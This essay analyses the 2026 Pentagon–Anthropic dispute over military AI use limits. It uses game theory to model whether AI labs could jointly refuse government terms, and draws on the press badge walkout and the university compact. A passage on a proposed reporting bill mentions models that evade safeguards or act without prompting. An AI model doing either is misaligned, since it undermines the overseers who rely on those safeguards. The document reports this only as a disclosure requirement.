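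That defense is that nobody wrote the law with today's AI in mind, as Amodei argued about records the government can buy without a warrant. Some people with long experience of government agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a letter to the leaders of the two congressional armed services committees. Its signatories, who include Michael Hayden, a retired general and former director of the CIA, ask Congress to "close loopholes" in the law on both subjects. The objection is that most companies think some law is out of date, and a company that fills the gaps as it sees fit is legislating without having been elected. A single lab can answer that its refusal binds nobody else, but several labs refusing together would find that harder to argue.

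Anthropic also claims to know where its model fails. According to Froman, its position is that its executives, not the government, are best placed to judge whether its systems can be used without humans in the loop. Some evidence suggests that machines do worse than people at military tasks. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. These figures are from an older system and are weak evidence about a 2026 frontier model. A customer can also run such tests itself. How many errors are tolerable in a war depends on the alternatives, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

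However, the Pentagon may not do the testing. Liang reports that its budget request would cut the office responsible for operational testing by two-thirds. If the Pentagon cuts its own testers, a builder's warning deserves more weight.

The last part of the labs' case concerns the punishment. Anthropic, the target, called the designation "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government", and many others agreed. Senator Markey's office's *Letter to DOD on AI Vendor Intimidation* (2026) calls the threats a "chilling abuse of government power". The signatories of the March letter called the designation a "category error", because Congress created the power to keep out foreign adversaries. Rosen notes that the government had previously used it against companies such as China's Huawei. Castro thinks the Pentagon is right not to let a vendor's ideology undermine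 lawful operations, but he also objects to using emergency and security powers to force a company to accept contract terms.

AFPI replies that conditional access is a security risk, whatever the vendor's motives. The courts have split over whether the law allows that reading. The argument goes too far as a general principle, because any AI company that updates its own models could alter them, including the eight that replaced Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's record of reasons "slim". MeriTalk reported that the ruling also left the Pentagon free to end the relationship by lawful means, so someone can oppose the punishment without thinking that the government must buy Claude.

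The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, brought together a digital rights group, the libertarian Cato Institute, a free speech foundation, a technology industry group and an association of First Amendment lawyers. AFPI says that it filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit case. The number of briefs does not decide who is right, but Weingast's model depends on people with different interests recognizing the same act as a breach, and the government's punishment of Anthropic came closer to being recognized that way than its demand did.

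### Leaving it to Congress

Castro and the signatories of the March letter think Congress should set these limits, not a Cabinet secretary or a chief executive. The Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic vs. the U.S. "Department of War"* (2026) supports both of Anthropic's limits but says vendors "must not hold veto power over defense policy". It warns that if each vendor negotiates its own terms, governments will look for the least restrictive one. It proposes common clauses for every vendor, including ones on audit logs and incident reports.

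This position combines the better arguments from both sides, since elected officials would decide and bring the law up to date. But some rule has to apply while Congress deliberates, and under the "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon can do as it chooses wherever Congress has not yet acted.

Politicians agree more about the content of the limits than the dispute suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited Vice President JD Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands when it asked Congress for safeguards on autonomous weapons (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Senator Coons's office says that vast majorities of Americans support both limits (*Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). But a senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict limits could "threaten military missions",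 according to Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026).

Several senators introduced bills. Senator Slotkin's would ban the use of AI for launching nuclear weapons, for domestic surveillance, and for lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would ban much the same uses, with an exception for some autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed focused on testing and certification.

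The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which it approved 18 to 9 on June 10. The Republican majority accepted text based largely on the Coons–Reed bill. The text contains Slotkin's three prohibitions and drops a waiver she had included. But Liang points out that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democrats' bills, and that it largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

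The committee's text would also set a different weapons limit from Anthropic's. It calls for a commander or operator to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force. A weapon that picked its own targets while an officer watched, ready to stop it, might well satisfy that wording, but it would breach Anthropic's limit if "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack.

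The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, mainly by telling it to update Directive 3000.09 and set up a program for reporting AI incidents. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). A week earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 on taking up its own bill, short of the 60 votes it needed. By mid-October, the Senate bill had still cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Congress had not passed a final bill by November 17, when Tiahrt (2026) urged it to do so in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Since the late 1970s, Congress has finished the bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which would have been mid-November. Just Security expected a compromise with at least some AI safeguards to pass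 in December or January.

If that happens, the labs will benefit because "all lawful uses" will cover less than it does now. But a lab that keeps a stricter limit will find it harder to argue that the law has not caught up, because Congress will have considered the question and chosen a looser one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an enemy sends hundreds of crewed aircraft and missiles at American forces, too fast for human crews to assign targets, and only one lab's model could assign them in time. The lab forbids fully autonomous weapons, and the president lawfully orders it to help. A refusal would be very hard to defend. O'Neill's argument is strongest in this case, and Amodei's argument from reliability is weakest, because the alternative to an unreliable defense may be no defense. The lab also could not complain that the government was misusing its powers, since even Castro, who objected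 to threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, describes mobilizing industry in emergencies as the act's purpose.

Labs could avoid the problem by writing an emergency exception in advance, as in Slotkin's bill. It lets the secretary waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of a human doing similar work. But the government decides when there is an emergency. The D.C. Circuit cited "an active military conflict" in April when it declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, and wars can last for years. If labs disagreed about whether an emergency was real, they would not challenge an abuse of the exception together. The Senate committee's version has no waiver, which makes it clearer but would be dangerous in the rare genuine emergency.

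Another problem is that a limit can serve the lab's own business. A lab might forbid the Pentagon to use its model's output to train another model, and call this a safeguard against the spread of dangerous AI. The rule would also stop the Pentagon from building a replacement, and Thayer's suspicion of profit-seeking companies would be justified. But a mixed motive proves little by itself. Anthropic's limits may please its staff and customers, and they protect it from blame if a weapon misfires. Having no limits can be good for business too. Flint holds up Cohere as an example of an AI company whose selling point is the customer's control.

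The more useful questions are whether the lab applies the limit to every customer and whether it keeps the limit when that is expensive. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract and more to keep its limit, while the imaginary lab would gain each time it enforced its rule. Rivals will ask the same questions, because they have no reason to take risks for a limit that mostly protects a competitor's market.

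The government might also demand more safety than a lab wants. In October, Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that the companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether their models had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, and would have to recertify their information at least every 90 days.

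A lab might refuse a sale because the reports would expose its secrets. Few people who cheered Anthropic's refusal would cheer that one, although both rest on the same right to decline a sale. Defenders of the Pentagon have a similar problem, because a future administration could use the authority they claim for elected officials to impose much stricter safety rules. The June 2026 export-control order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, shows that even this administration sometimes wants less AI in use.

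Whether a demand is an abuse therefore depends more on how the government makes it and what happens to those who refuse than on whether it asks for more safety or less. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would come from Congress, apply to every large contractor and let a company refuse by giving up the work. Hegseth's January memorandum was also a general rule that vendors could refuse by giving up the business, until the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for doing so.

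### What the labs would have to agree on

OpenAI accepted the clause, but Rosen notes that it reportedly negotiated safeguards on the same two subjects, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic roughly agreed about which uses were wrong but disagreed about whether a lab could accept the government's wording and rely on safeguards inside it.

In the two-lab game, a bystander joins a challenge if it minds the breach by more than 1, the amount it loses by challenging. A lab that thinks the Pentagon is entitled to the clause does not mind at all, so it stands by. A lab that only wants the contract can claim the same belief, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. Anthropic could not have known how many of its rivals were sincere, which made relying on them riskier. Disagreement over whether the demand is legitimate is probably enough by itself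 to prevent a joint refusal of the clause.

Believing that the demand was legitimate does not explain why labs would stand by during the punishment. A lab could think the Pentagon was entitled to ask for the clause and still mind very much that it blacklisted a company for refusing, since the lab may one day want to refuse a demand too. Yet only one signatory to the March letter, Sean White of Inflection AI, ran an AI company, and in May eight companies signed agreements that left Anthropic out. Money and fear explain the labs' behavior better than principle does.

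A joint stand against blacklisting would therefore be easier to justify than a joint refusal to sell, and it would win allies who reject Anthropic's two limits. It would also achieve less, because it would protect a lab's freedom to refuse the Pentagon but would not stop the Pentagon from buying the same use from another lab willing to sell it.

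## Knowing that others will resist

In the two-lab game, a lab will resist only if it expects the other to resist too. Labs may therefore fold even if every one of them privately thinks that blacklisting a company for refusing a contract term is an abuse. Lab A may be sure that Lab B shares this opinion and still fold, because it doubts that B knows A holds it.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private messages are a poor way to create it. If A emails B to say "I will refuse if you do", A can't be sure that B read the message, and if B replies, B can't be sure that A saw the reply. A public announcement avoids the problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it.

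The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public rituals matter partly because each person present can see that the others are present. People watching a presidential inauguration, for example, learn that everyone else is also learning who the president is (Postrel, *From weddings to football*). Chwe has also described a soap opera that seemed to affect villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where each listener knew that others were listening (*Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*).

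*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they earned only if the partner also chose this. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both of them or each learned the payoffs separately.

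Even with common knowledge of everyone's opinions, the two-lab game still has two equilibria, and the labs have to settle on one. The economist Thomas Schelling thought people often do this with a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11:40 for meeting someone, but people expect each other to pick it. Labs that want to refuse together similarly need a limit and a date that each expects the others to choose.

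### How sure a lab has to be

In the table where the government targets both labs, a lab that folds gets 5 whatever the other does. A lab that resists gets 7 if the other resists too and 4 if it doesn't. If A thinks there is a chance x that B will resist, A can expect 7x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + 3x, from resisting. That is at least 5 when x is 1/3 or more, so A can sensibly resist even if it thinks B will probably fold.

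Now let the government impose an extra penalty r on a lab that resists alone. Lone resistance pays 4 − r, and resisting is worthwhile when 7x + (4 − r)(1 − x) is at least 5. Rearranged, this is

x ≥ (1 + r)/(3 + r).

With no extra penalty, a lab needs at least a 1/3 chance that the other will resist, as before. That rises to 2/3 at r = 3 and 5/6 at r = 9. It never reaches 1, so two labs that were each certain the other would resist could ignore any penalty of this kind. But the larger the penalty, the less doubt it takes to make them fold.

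This gives a government a reason to punish the first refuser publicly. Suppose B and C have watched A suffer. B now knows that refusing alone is harmful, so it needs more confidence that C will refuse too. B also knows that C saw the punishment and needs more confidence in B, which makes C less likely to refuse. If only B had found out about the punishment, B would still be frightened but would have no reason to think that C was too. Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment on social media, so every AI vendor learned of it at about the same time and knew that its rivals had too. The two men may have been writing mainly for their supporters, but the effect on the other labs would be much the same.

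Publicity can also work against the government, because everyone sees it if the punishment fails. After Harvard openly defied the administration, the White House cut billions of dollars from Harvard's research funding, and a federal judge reversed the cuts in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A university deciding that October whether to refuse a federal demand knew about both the cuts and their reversal.

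The formula also assumes that joint resistance succeeds and goes unpunished. If the government penalized joint resisters by r as well, each would get 7 − r, and resisting would not be worthwhile for any r above 2, even if each lab were certain the others would resist. But punishing every lab would hurt a government that needs what they supply.

### Who goes first

When more than two organizations are involved, they may refuse one after another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the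 riot would stop at one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Four labs with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would likewise all end up refusing. If fear of punishment raises the lowest threshold from 0 to 1, none of them refuses, although the other three are just as willing as before. The government therefore only has to frighten the boldest lab to stop all four from refusing. Rachel Cohen, a lawyer who resigned from the firm Skadden, Arps after organizing a protest letter about attacks on law firms, described a similar problem in her profession. She said that the large firms' aversion to risk "makes people believe that it is always bad to be a first-mover", as quoted in The Contrarian's *How to beat back Trump's divide & conquer strategy*.

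Thresholds are also hard to see because people may hide what they want under social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In a country where nearly everyone dislikes the government but praises it in public, each person may think that few others dislike it. Melting Asphalt's *Common Knowledge* calls this "closeted knowledge" and uses North Korea as its example. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them.

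The other vendors that Hegseth cited to Amodei may not have shared Anthropic's concerns, or they may have kept quiet to protect their business. Apart from employees who signed open letters, people at the labs said little that would help outsiders tell which. A lab may also advertise limits that it is privately ready to drop, and a rival that relied on those limits would overestimate x.

So far, we have assumed that each lab knows the payoffs exactly. In a global game, each player instead sees the underlying situation with a small error. Morris and Shin explain in *Global Games* that if acting becomes more attractive as others act, such a game often has only one equilibrium, even when the same game without errors has several.

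Suppose the labs are slightly unsure how determined the government is. A very weak government would back down if even one lab resisted, a very determined one would not back down even if both did, and in the middle cases the payoffs are those in the table. A lab that thinks it can win alone resists. A lab whose estimate of the government's determination is just a little higher can't tell whether the other lab's estimate is above or below its own, so it puts the chance that the other will resist at about one half. It needs only 1/3, so it resists too. The same reasoning then applies to a lab with a slightly higher estimate, and so on through all the middle cases. With r = 3, however, a lab needs a chance of 2/3, so one half is not enough. The reasoning then starts from a lab that thinks the government would never back down and runs in the opposite direction, so labs fold in all the middle cases.

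In this example, the labs switch from resisting to surrendering at r = 1, where the chance needed is exactly one half, so a penalty slightly larger than the ordinary cost of a challenge is enough to make them surrender. The result is less reliable when the labs also share precise public information, such as a joint pledge or the known fate of the last lab that refused. Each lab can then base its expectations on what everyone saw, and either resistance or surrender may become possible again.

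### The press badges and the compact

In the autumn of 2025, two groups of organizations came close to refusing the government unanimously.

On September 19, the Pentagon gave the reporters who covered it a 17-page memorandum of new rules. They had to pledge to get approval before releasing information they gathered there, even if it was unclassified, or risk losing their building badges (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Pete Hegseth restricts journalists' access inside Pentagon*). Hegseth called the rules "common sense" and said that signing meant acknowledging them, not necessarily agreeing with them. The government's lawyers later argued that the rules were meant to keep people who posed a security risk from having broad access to military headquarters (Kunzelman (2026), *Judge sides with New York Times in challenge to Pentagon policy*).

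After criticism, the Pentagon delayed the rules, then gave outlets until October 14 to sign. On October 13, the New York Times, the Associated Press and the conservative network Newsmax said they would not. Hegseth reposted the Times's statement with a waving-hand emoji (MPR News, *New York Times, AP, Newsmax among news outlets who say they won't*, 2025). The next day, CNN, NBC, ABC, CBS and Fox News, Hegseth's former employer, jointly said they were joining "virtually every other news organization" in declining (Zeale, *Major news outlets reject Pentagon's new press access policy*, 2025). *Major US news outlets reject Pentagon's new press rules* (Fatimah, 2025) counted at least 30 refusals. At 4 p.m. on October 15, between 40 and 50 journalists handed in their badges and left the building together. The Pentagon Press Association represented 56 outlets, and only One America News had signed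 (Bauder, *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon*, 2025).

The Pentagon did not back down. It filled the press room mostly with conservative outlets that accepted the rules, and the Times sued in December. On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman found the rules on revoking badges unconstitutional and ordered the Pentagon to restore the badges of seven Times journalists. Three days later the Pentagon announced that it would move reporters to an annex and require escorts, and in April Friedman held that this violated his order. The D.C. Circuit then paused his ban on mandatory escorts because it thought escorts served "important national security interests" (RCFP's *Federal judge* (2026)). The Times filed a second lawsuit in May, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In July the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to let the escort rule stand for now (CBS News' *Appeals court keeps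 in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026)) and agreed to speed up the appeal (Singh (2026), *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*). Nine months after the walkout, the outlets had won in the lower court but had not regained their old access.

The universities' turn began on October 1, when the White House sent nine of them a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". It offered preferential access to federal funds to universities that agreed to freeze tuition for five years, limit international enrollment, require standardized tests and bar transgender people from restrooms and sports teams that match their gender identity. The deadline was October 20 (OPB's *As deadline for Trump's colleges compact looms, schools signal dissent* (2025)). The America First Policy Institute's *Creating a New Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher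 Education* (2026) defends the compact as an open statement of what the government expected for the more than $200 billion that taxpayers invest in colleges.

MIT refused first, on October 10. Brown, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California followed, then Virginia on October 17 and Dartmouth on October 18 (Eos' *Universities reject Trump funding deal*). The University of Arizona declined on the day of the deadline, and its president wrote that it sought "no special treatment" (Axios' *Colleges turn down Trump's "compact" agreement offer*, 2025). By then seven of the nine had refused, and Texas and Vanderbilt had given no public answer. AAUP's *Defeating Trump's "Loyalty Oath" Compacts* credits campus protests for the refusals, including a march of more than a thousand people in Virginia hours before the university refused. The AAUP, a professors' association,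 helped organize the opposition, so it has a reason to stress the protests.

The administration opened the compact to all colleges in late October, but the American Council on Education, the main lobby for colleges, now calls it "unsuccessful" (ACE's *Department of Education Issues National Call to Action for Campuses* (2026)). In August 2026 the Department of Education replaced the compact with a request that college leaders describe publicly how they are addressing the department's priorities. According to Steptoe's *New Call to Action Seeks Alignment Between Institutions and Department of Education*, the department says the request carries no direct penalties or awards.

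In both cases, the government made it easier for its targets to coordinate. It gave them all the same text, so every refusal meant the same thing. They also shared a deadline, so each organization knew when the others would have to decide. Since the government approached them all at once, none could safely stand by, as lab B can in the game where the government targets only A. The early refusals were public, which made later ones less risky. Chris Glass, a professor at Boston College, said the compact "forces all nine institutions to reveal their positions" (The PIE News' *MIT rejects Trump's preferential funding offer*). Dartmouth might have refused without MIT's example, so the order of events doesn't prove that one refusal caused another. But the five networks mentioned the other refusals in their statement, which suggests that it mattered to them that others had refused.

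The 2026 request to colleges has fewer of these features. The department says there is "no single template" for an answer, so a college can endorse some priorities and ignore others without refusing anything. *A Call for Unity* (2026), an appeal from AGB, an association of governing boards, warns that the letter is "meant to fracture us". A gentler request may divide the colleges more effectively than the compact did, because it gives them nothing to refuse together.

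### Whether refusing was cheap

These refusals are good evidence for the labs only if the outlets lost something by refusing. They probably lost less than they would have by signing. Nancy Youssef of The Atlantic, who had kept a desk at the Pentagon since 2007, told Bauder that agreeing not to solicit information would mean agreeing not to be a journalist. Outlets that refused went on covering the military, and some people argued that the best military reporting was still to come, according to CJR's *The Pentagon Press Corps Is Gone* (2025). Refusing did hurt them, since the Pentagon kept major outlets out of its question-and-answer sessions and some of their sources became more afraid to talk. But One America News could hardly take the Times's readers by having a desk in the building. If an outlet would have refused even alone, the chance it needed that others would refuse was zero, and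 common knowledge had little to do with its decision.

Refusing the compact was riskier. TribLive reported that a White House official said federal funding would not be limited to signers. But the compact itself, as quoted in Steptoe's *Update on the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education*, said that colleges could choose other values "if the institution elects to forego federal benefits". A university president who remembered Harvard could reasonably take that as a threat to all federal money. Signing was also risky, because Governor Gavin Newsom threatened to take billions in state funding from any California university that signed, and the University of Southern California was one of the nine. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for folding, and here California was threatening to impose one.

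Universities have behaved differently when the government dealt with them individually, and seven colleges have settled separately (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz (2025), *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges*). The refusals of 2025 are therefore decent evidence that a shared text and deadline help organizations that already want to refuse, but much weaker evidence of what a lab would do if refusing could cost it billions.

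The press case also suggests that a government may not back down when everyone refuses, although it does in the model. The Pentagon lost nearly its whole press corps and carried on. But it can do without the Times more easily than it can do without every frontier AI model, so a joint refusal by the labs might have been more likely to succeed.

### Limits that rivals can recognize

Like the universities, the labs faced common terms and a common deadline, which Hegseth's January memorandum set for early July. But unlike the universities, no lab had to answer publicly on a particular day, because each negotiated its own contract in private. In the week of the ultimatum to Anthropic, Elon Musk's lab xAI reportedly became the first to agree to let the Pentagon use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions. The other labs could see this before Anthropic's deadline.

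Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published days before that deadline, urged OpenAI and Google to refuse alongside Anthropic, arguing that the scarcity of frontier models "creates leverage, but only if it is exercised collectively". The labs would first have needed a limit that meant the same thing to all of them, and their published wording had differed for years. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, but Google dropped both commitments in February 2025. Anthropic's surveillance limit concerns mass surveillance of Americans, so a program that searched foreigners' records might have broken Google's old rule but not Anthropic's. A missile that fires only when a person approves the shot would have broken Google's old weapons rule, but Anthropic allows it.

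Even the weapons limit, the clearer of Anthropic's two, has borderline cases. Warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, and few people would want a ban to cover them. A drone might lose its radio link after an operator chooses the target, then finish the attack by itself. Whether that counts as "fully autonomous" depends on whether the person must approve the target or the moment of attack.

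Rivals also need to be able to see a breach. Everyone could tell which outlets had signed the press rules. But as Just Security points out, a lab has no practical way to check how the military uses its model in classified work, let alone how it uses a rival's. Often rivals can see only what a lab has agreed to, and if the contract is secret, they may not see even that.

The clearest line the labs could have drawn in early 2026 was therefore to refuse to sign the clause. The Pentagon had supplied the wording, so there would have been little room to argue about whether a lab had accepted it. But the clause covers countless harmless uses, and a lab that thinks the Pentagon is entitled to it would not join the refusal. Limits on surveillance and weapons address the harm more directly, but labs could more easily interpret them in different ways. Narrower wording could help, if the contracts were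 public. A ban on building profiles of named Americans from purchased location records would cover less than a ban on "mass surveillance", but two labs reading the same contract would be much more likely to agree on whether it allowed such profiling.

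## Divide and rule among competitors

Two labs that read the same contract the same way could still fail to act together, because the government can reward one of them for standing aside. In the two-lab game, B had a reason to do nothing when the government targeted only A, even though it got no reward for doing so. A real government has contracts to award, and B is the obvious firm to receive the one A loses.

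### Paying the bystander

The economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier (2004) studied this kind of bribe in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* to explain how rulers who impoverish almost everyone stay in power. In their model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers heavily. Either group can propose removing the ruler, but this succeeds only if the other group agrees. If one group proposes it, the ruler raises that group's taxes to a punitive level and offers the money to the other group for its support. The other group accepts if the bribe is worth more to it than a better government would be. Both groups foresee this, so neither makes the proposal and the ruler never has to pay. The strategy works best when the ruler has income from elsewhere, such as oil or foreign aid, and when the groups care little about the future.

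Like the oil money, the Pentagon's budget does not come from the labs. The Pentagon can also give a punished lab's business to a rival, much as the ruler passes on the punitive tax. But Anthropic refused despite the threat, so the Pentagon had to carry it out.

To see how large a reward has to be, suppose the government pays B an amount b in every period for standing by. As before, p is the chance in each later period that the government targets B, and δ is the weight B gives to a payoff one period ahead. Standing by gives B 8 + b today and, on average, 8 + b − 3p in each later period. Helping A gives B 7 today and 8 in each later period. Helping therefore costs 1 + b today and gains 3p − b in every period after that, so it pays when

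(3p − b)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + b,

or, rearranged, when δ is at least (1 + b)/(1 + 3p). The table gives the smallest δ at which B should help.

| Reward per period | B is certain to be targeted (p = 1) | Even odds (p = 1/2) | One chance in ten (p = 1/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | never |
| b = 2 | 0.75 | never | never |

A reward of 1 doubles the weight that B must give to the future. Without a reward, a lab that saw a one-in-four chance each year of the contest ending should have helped if it put the yearly risk to itself at about 16 percent or more. With a reward of 1, that threshold rises to about 65 percent.

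No amount of patience is enough when b is at least 3p, because B then receives at least as much in each period as it expects to lose. When p is 0.5, that threshold is a payment of 1.5, half of what B would lose in a period when the government targeted it. The government can also reach the threshold by persuading B that it is safe, which lowers p. A lab with no safety limits needs neither money nor reassurance, because it loses nothing when the government overrides such limits, so the 3 in the formula becomes 0.

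The formula assumes that B keeps its reward even in a period when the government targets it. If B would lose the reward too, it has more reason to help, and with b = 1 and even odds the necessary δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. A lab offered a contract for standing by should therefore ask whether the contract would survive the lab's own first refusal, since Anthropic's did not.

A firm that stands by while the government targets a competitor may get some of its reward from the market, as when rivals tried to take clients and partners from targeted law firms. But customers and staff can reduce that reward by punishing the firm.

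### Winning over enough of them

A government that deals with more than two labs does not have to win over all the bystanders. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) found the same for a monopolist that asks its customers to promise not to buy from any competitor. The promises hurt the customers, because a competitor would bring prices down. But a competitor needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If there are 100 customers and a competitor needs 15, the monopolist can keep it out with only 86 signatures. A customer that expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, so it signs without being paid.

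The monopolist can also approach customers publicly, one at a time. In the paper's example, it needs 90 of 100 customers to sign, each customer loses 14 if there is no competitor, and the monopolist earns 10 per customer, or 1,000 in all, if it keeps competitors out. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than it would earn. But if it pays the first 70 customers 14 each, for a total of 980, it needs only 20 of the remaining 30. Everyone can see that it would pay 20 of them a total of 280 to secure the 300 it earns from those 30. The next customer therefore cannot stop the plan by refusing and signs without payment, as do the others.

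The Pentagon is a buyer rather than a seller, and a lab that accepts the "all lawful uses" clause does not promise to shun Anthropic. But the Pentagon also needs only enough signatures. If any one of four labs could do the work alone, the Pentagon needs only one to sign, so a joint refusal works only if all four refuse. With the payoffs used earlier, a lab facing one rival should resist if it thinks the rival is at least 1/3 likely to resist. If it faces three rivals who decide independently, each must be about 69 percent likely to resist to give a 1/3 chance that all three do. With seven rivals, each must be about 85 percent likely to resist.

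Rasmusen and colleagues call a customer "crucial" if its refusal could still defeat the monopolist's plan, and the monopolist has to pay only those customers. Similarly, a lab has the most bargaining power while the Pentagon has no good replacement for it, and it loses much of that power once another capable lab signs.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that if the monopolist must make every customer the same offer, it relies on customers failing to coordinate. If it can offer different customers different terms, it can exclude competitors profitably even when customers coordinate well, by making a good offer to some of them at the expense of the rest.

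Landeo and Spier tested this in a laboratory study also titled *Naked Exclusion*. When the seller had to treat buyers alike, letting the buyers have nonbinding talks beforehand weakened the exclusive contracts and got the buyers better terms. When the seller could discriminate and the buyers could talk, the exclusion rate rose. This is another reason to think January was the labs' best chance to refuse together.

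### How the rivals signed

The Pentagon was bargaining with the other labs while it threatened Anthropic. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 19, 2026) described talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI about moving their models into classified systems. One source conceded that the quarrel with Anthropic helped set the tone for those talks. A senior official said that one of the three labs had already accepted "all lawful use" and that the administration was confident the other two would. People familiar with the talks told Axios that this was much less certain. Whether or not the official meant the claim as a tactic, it gave any lab that read it reason to think its rivals were less likely to refuse.

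xAI was the lab that had accepted. By February 23, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, it had signed an agreement for classified use on those terms, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Musk had criticized rivals' approach to safety as "woke", so xAI was probably close to the bystander with no limits to lose. But Grok was not a full substitute for Claude, and officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. OpenAI and Google were therefore still crucial in Rasmusen and colleagues' sense, and the Pentagon sped up its talks with both.

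On the evening of February 26, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic and that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry". He also wrote that he was seeking a deal. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wanted a contract that allowed every use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to running in the cloud, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

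More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. They wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if the companies did not know where the others stood (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). That is correct for a coordination game, but if the reward for signing is large, a lab that knows its rival will refuse may see an opportunity. Altman's memo reached the press within a day, so the other labs learned OpenAI's stated position, which was that it shared the limits and wanted the contract.

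On the afternoon of February 27, Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. OpenAI reached the agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*).

### Altman's defense and the revision

The next evening, Altman answered questions on X. He said the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but that he had moved quickly to calm a fight that might have ended with the government nationalizing a lab or forcing one to supply its technology. If the deal led to de-escalation, he said, "we will look like geniuses", and if not, people would go on calling OpenAI rushed and careless (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He called the designation of Anthropic "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it.

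By that test the deal did not work for Anthropic, which Hegseth formally designated a supply chain risk a few days later. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Altman could claim some credit for that, but no evidence shows whether the deal contributed.

Altman also had a reason of principle, and it suited OpenAI's business. He said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as though they were more powerful than the government, and of a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance. A lab with both fears might keep a limit for itself and still refuse to fight the government over it.

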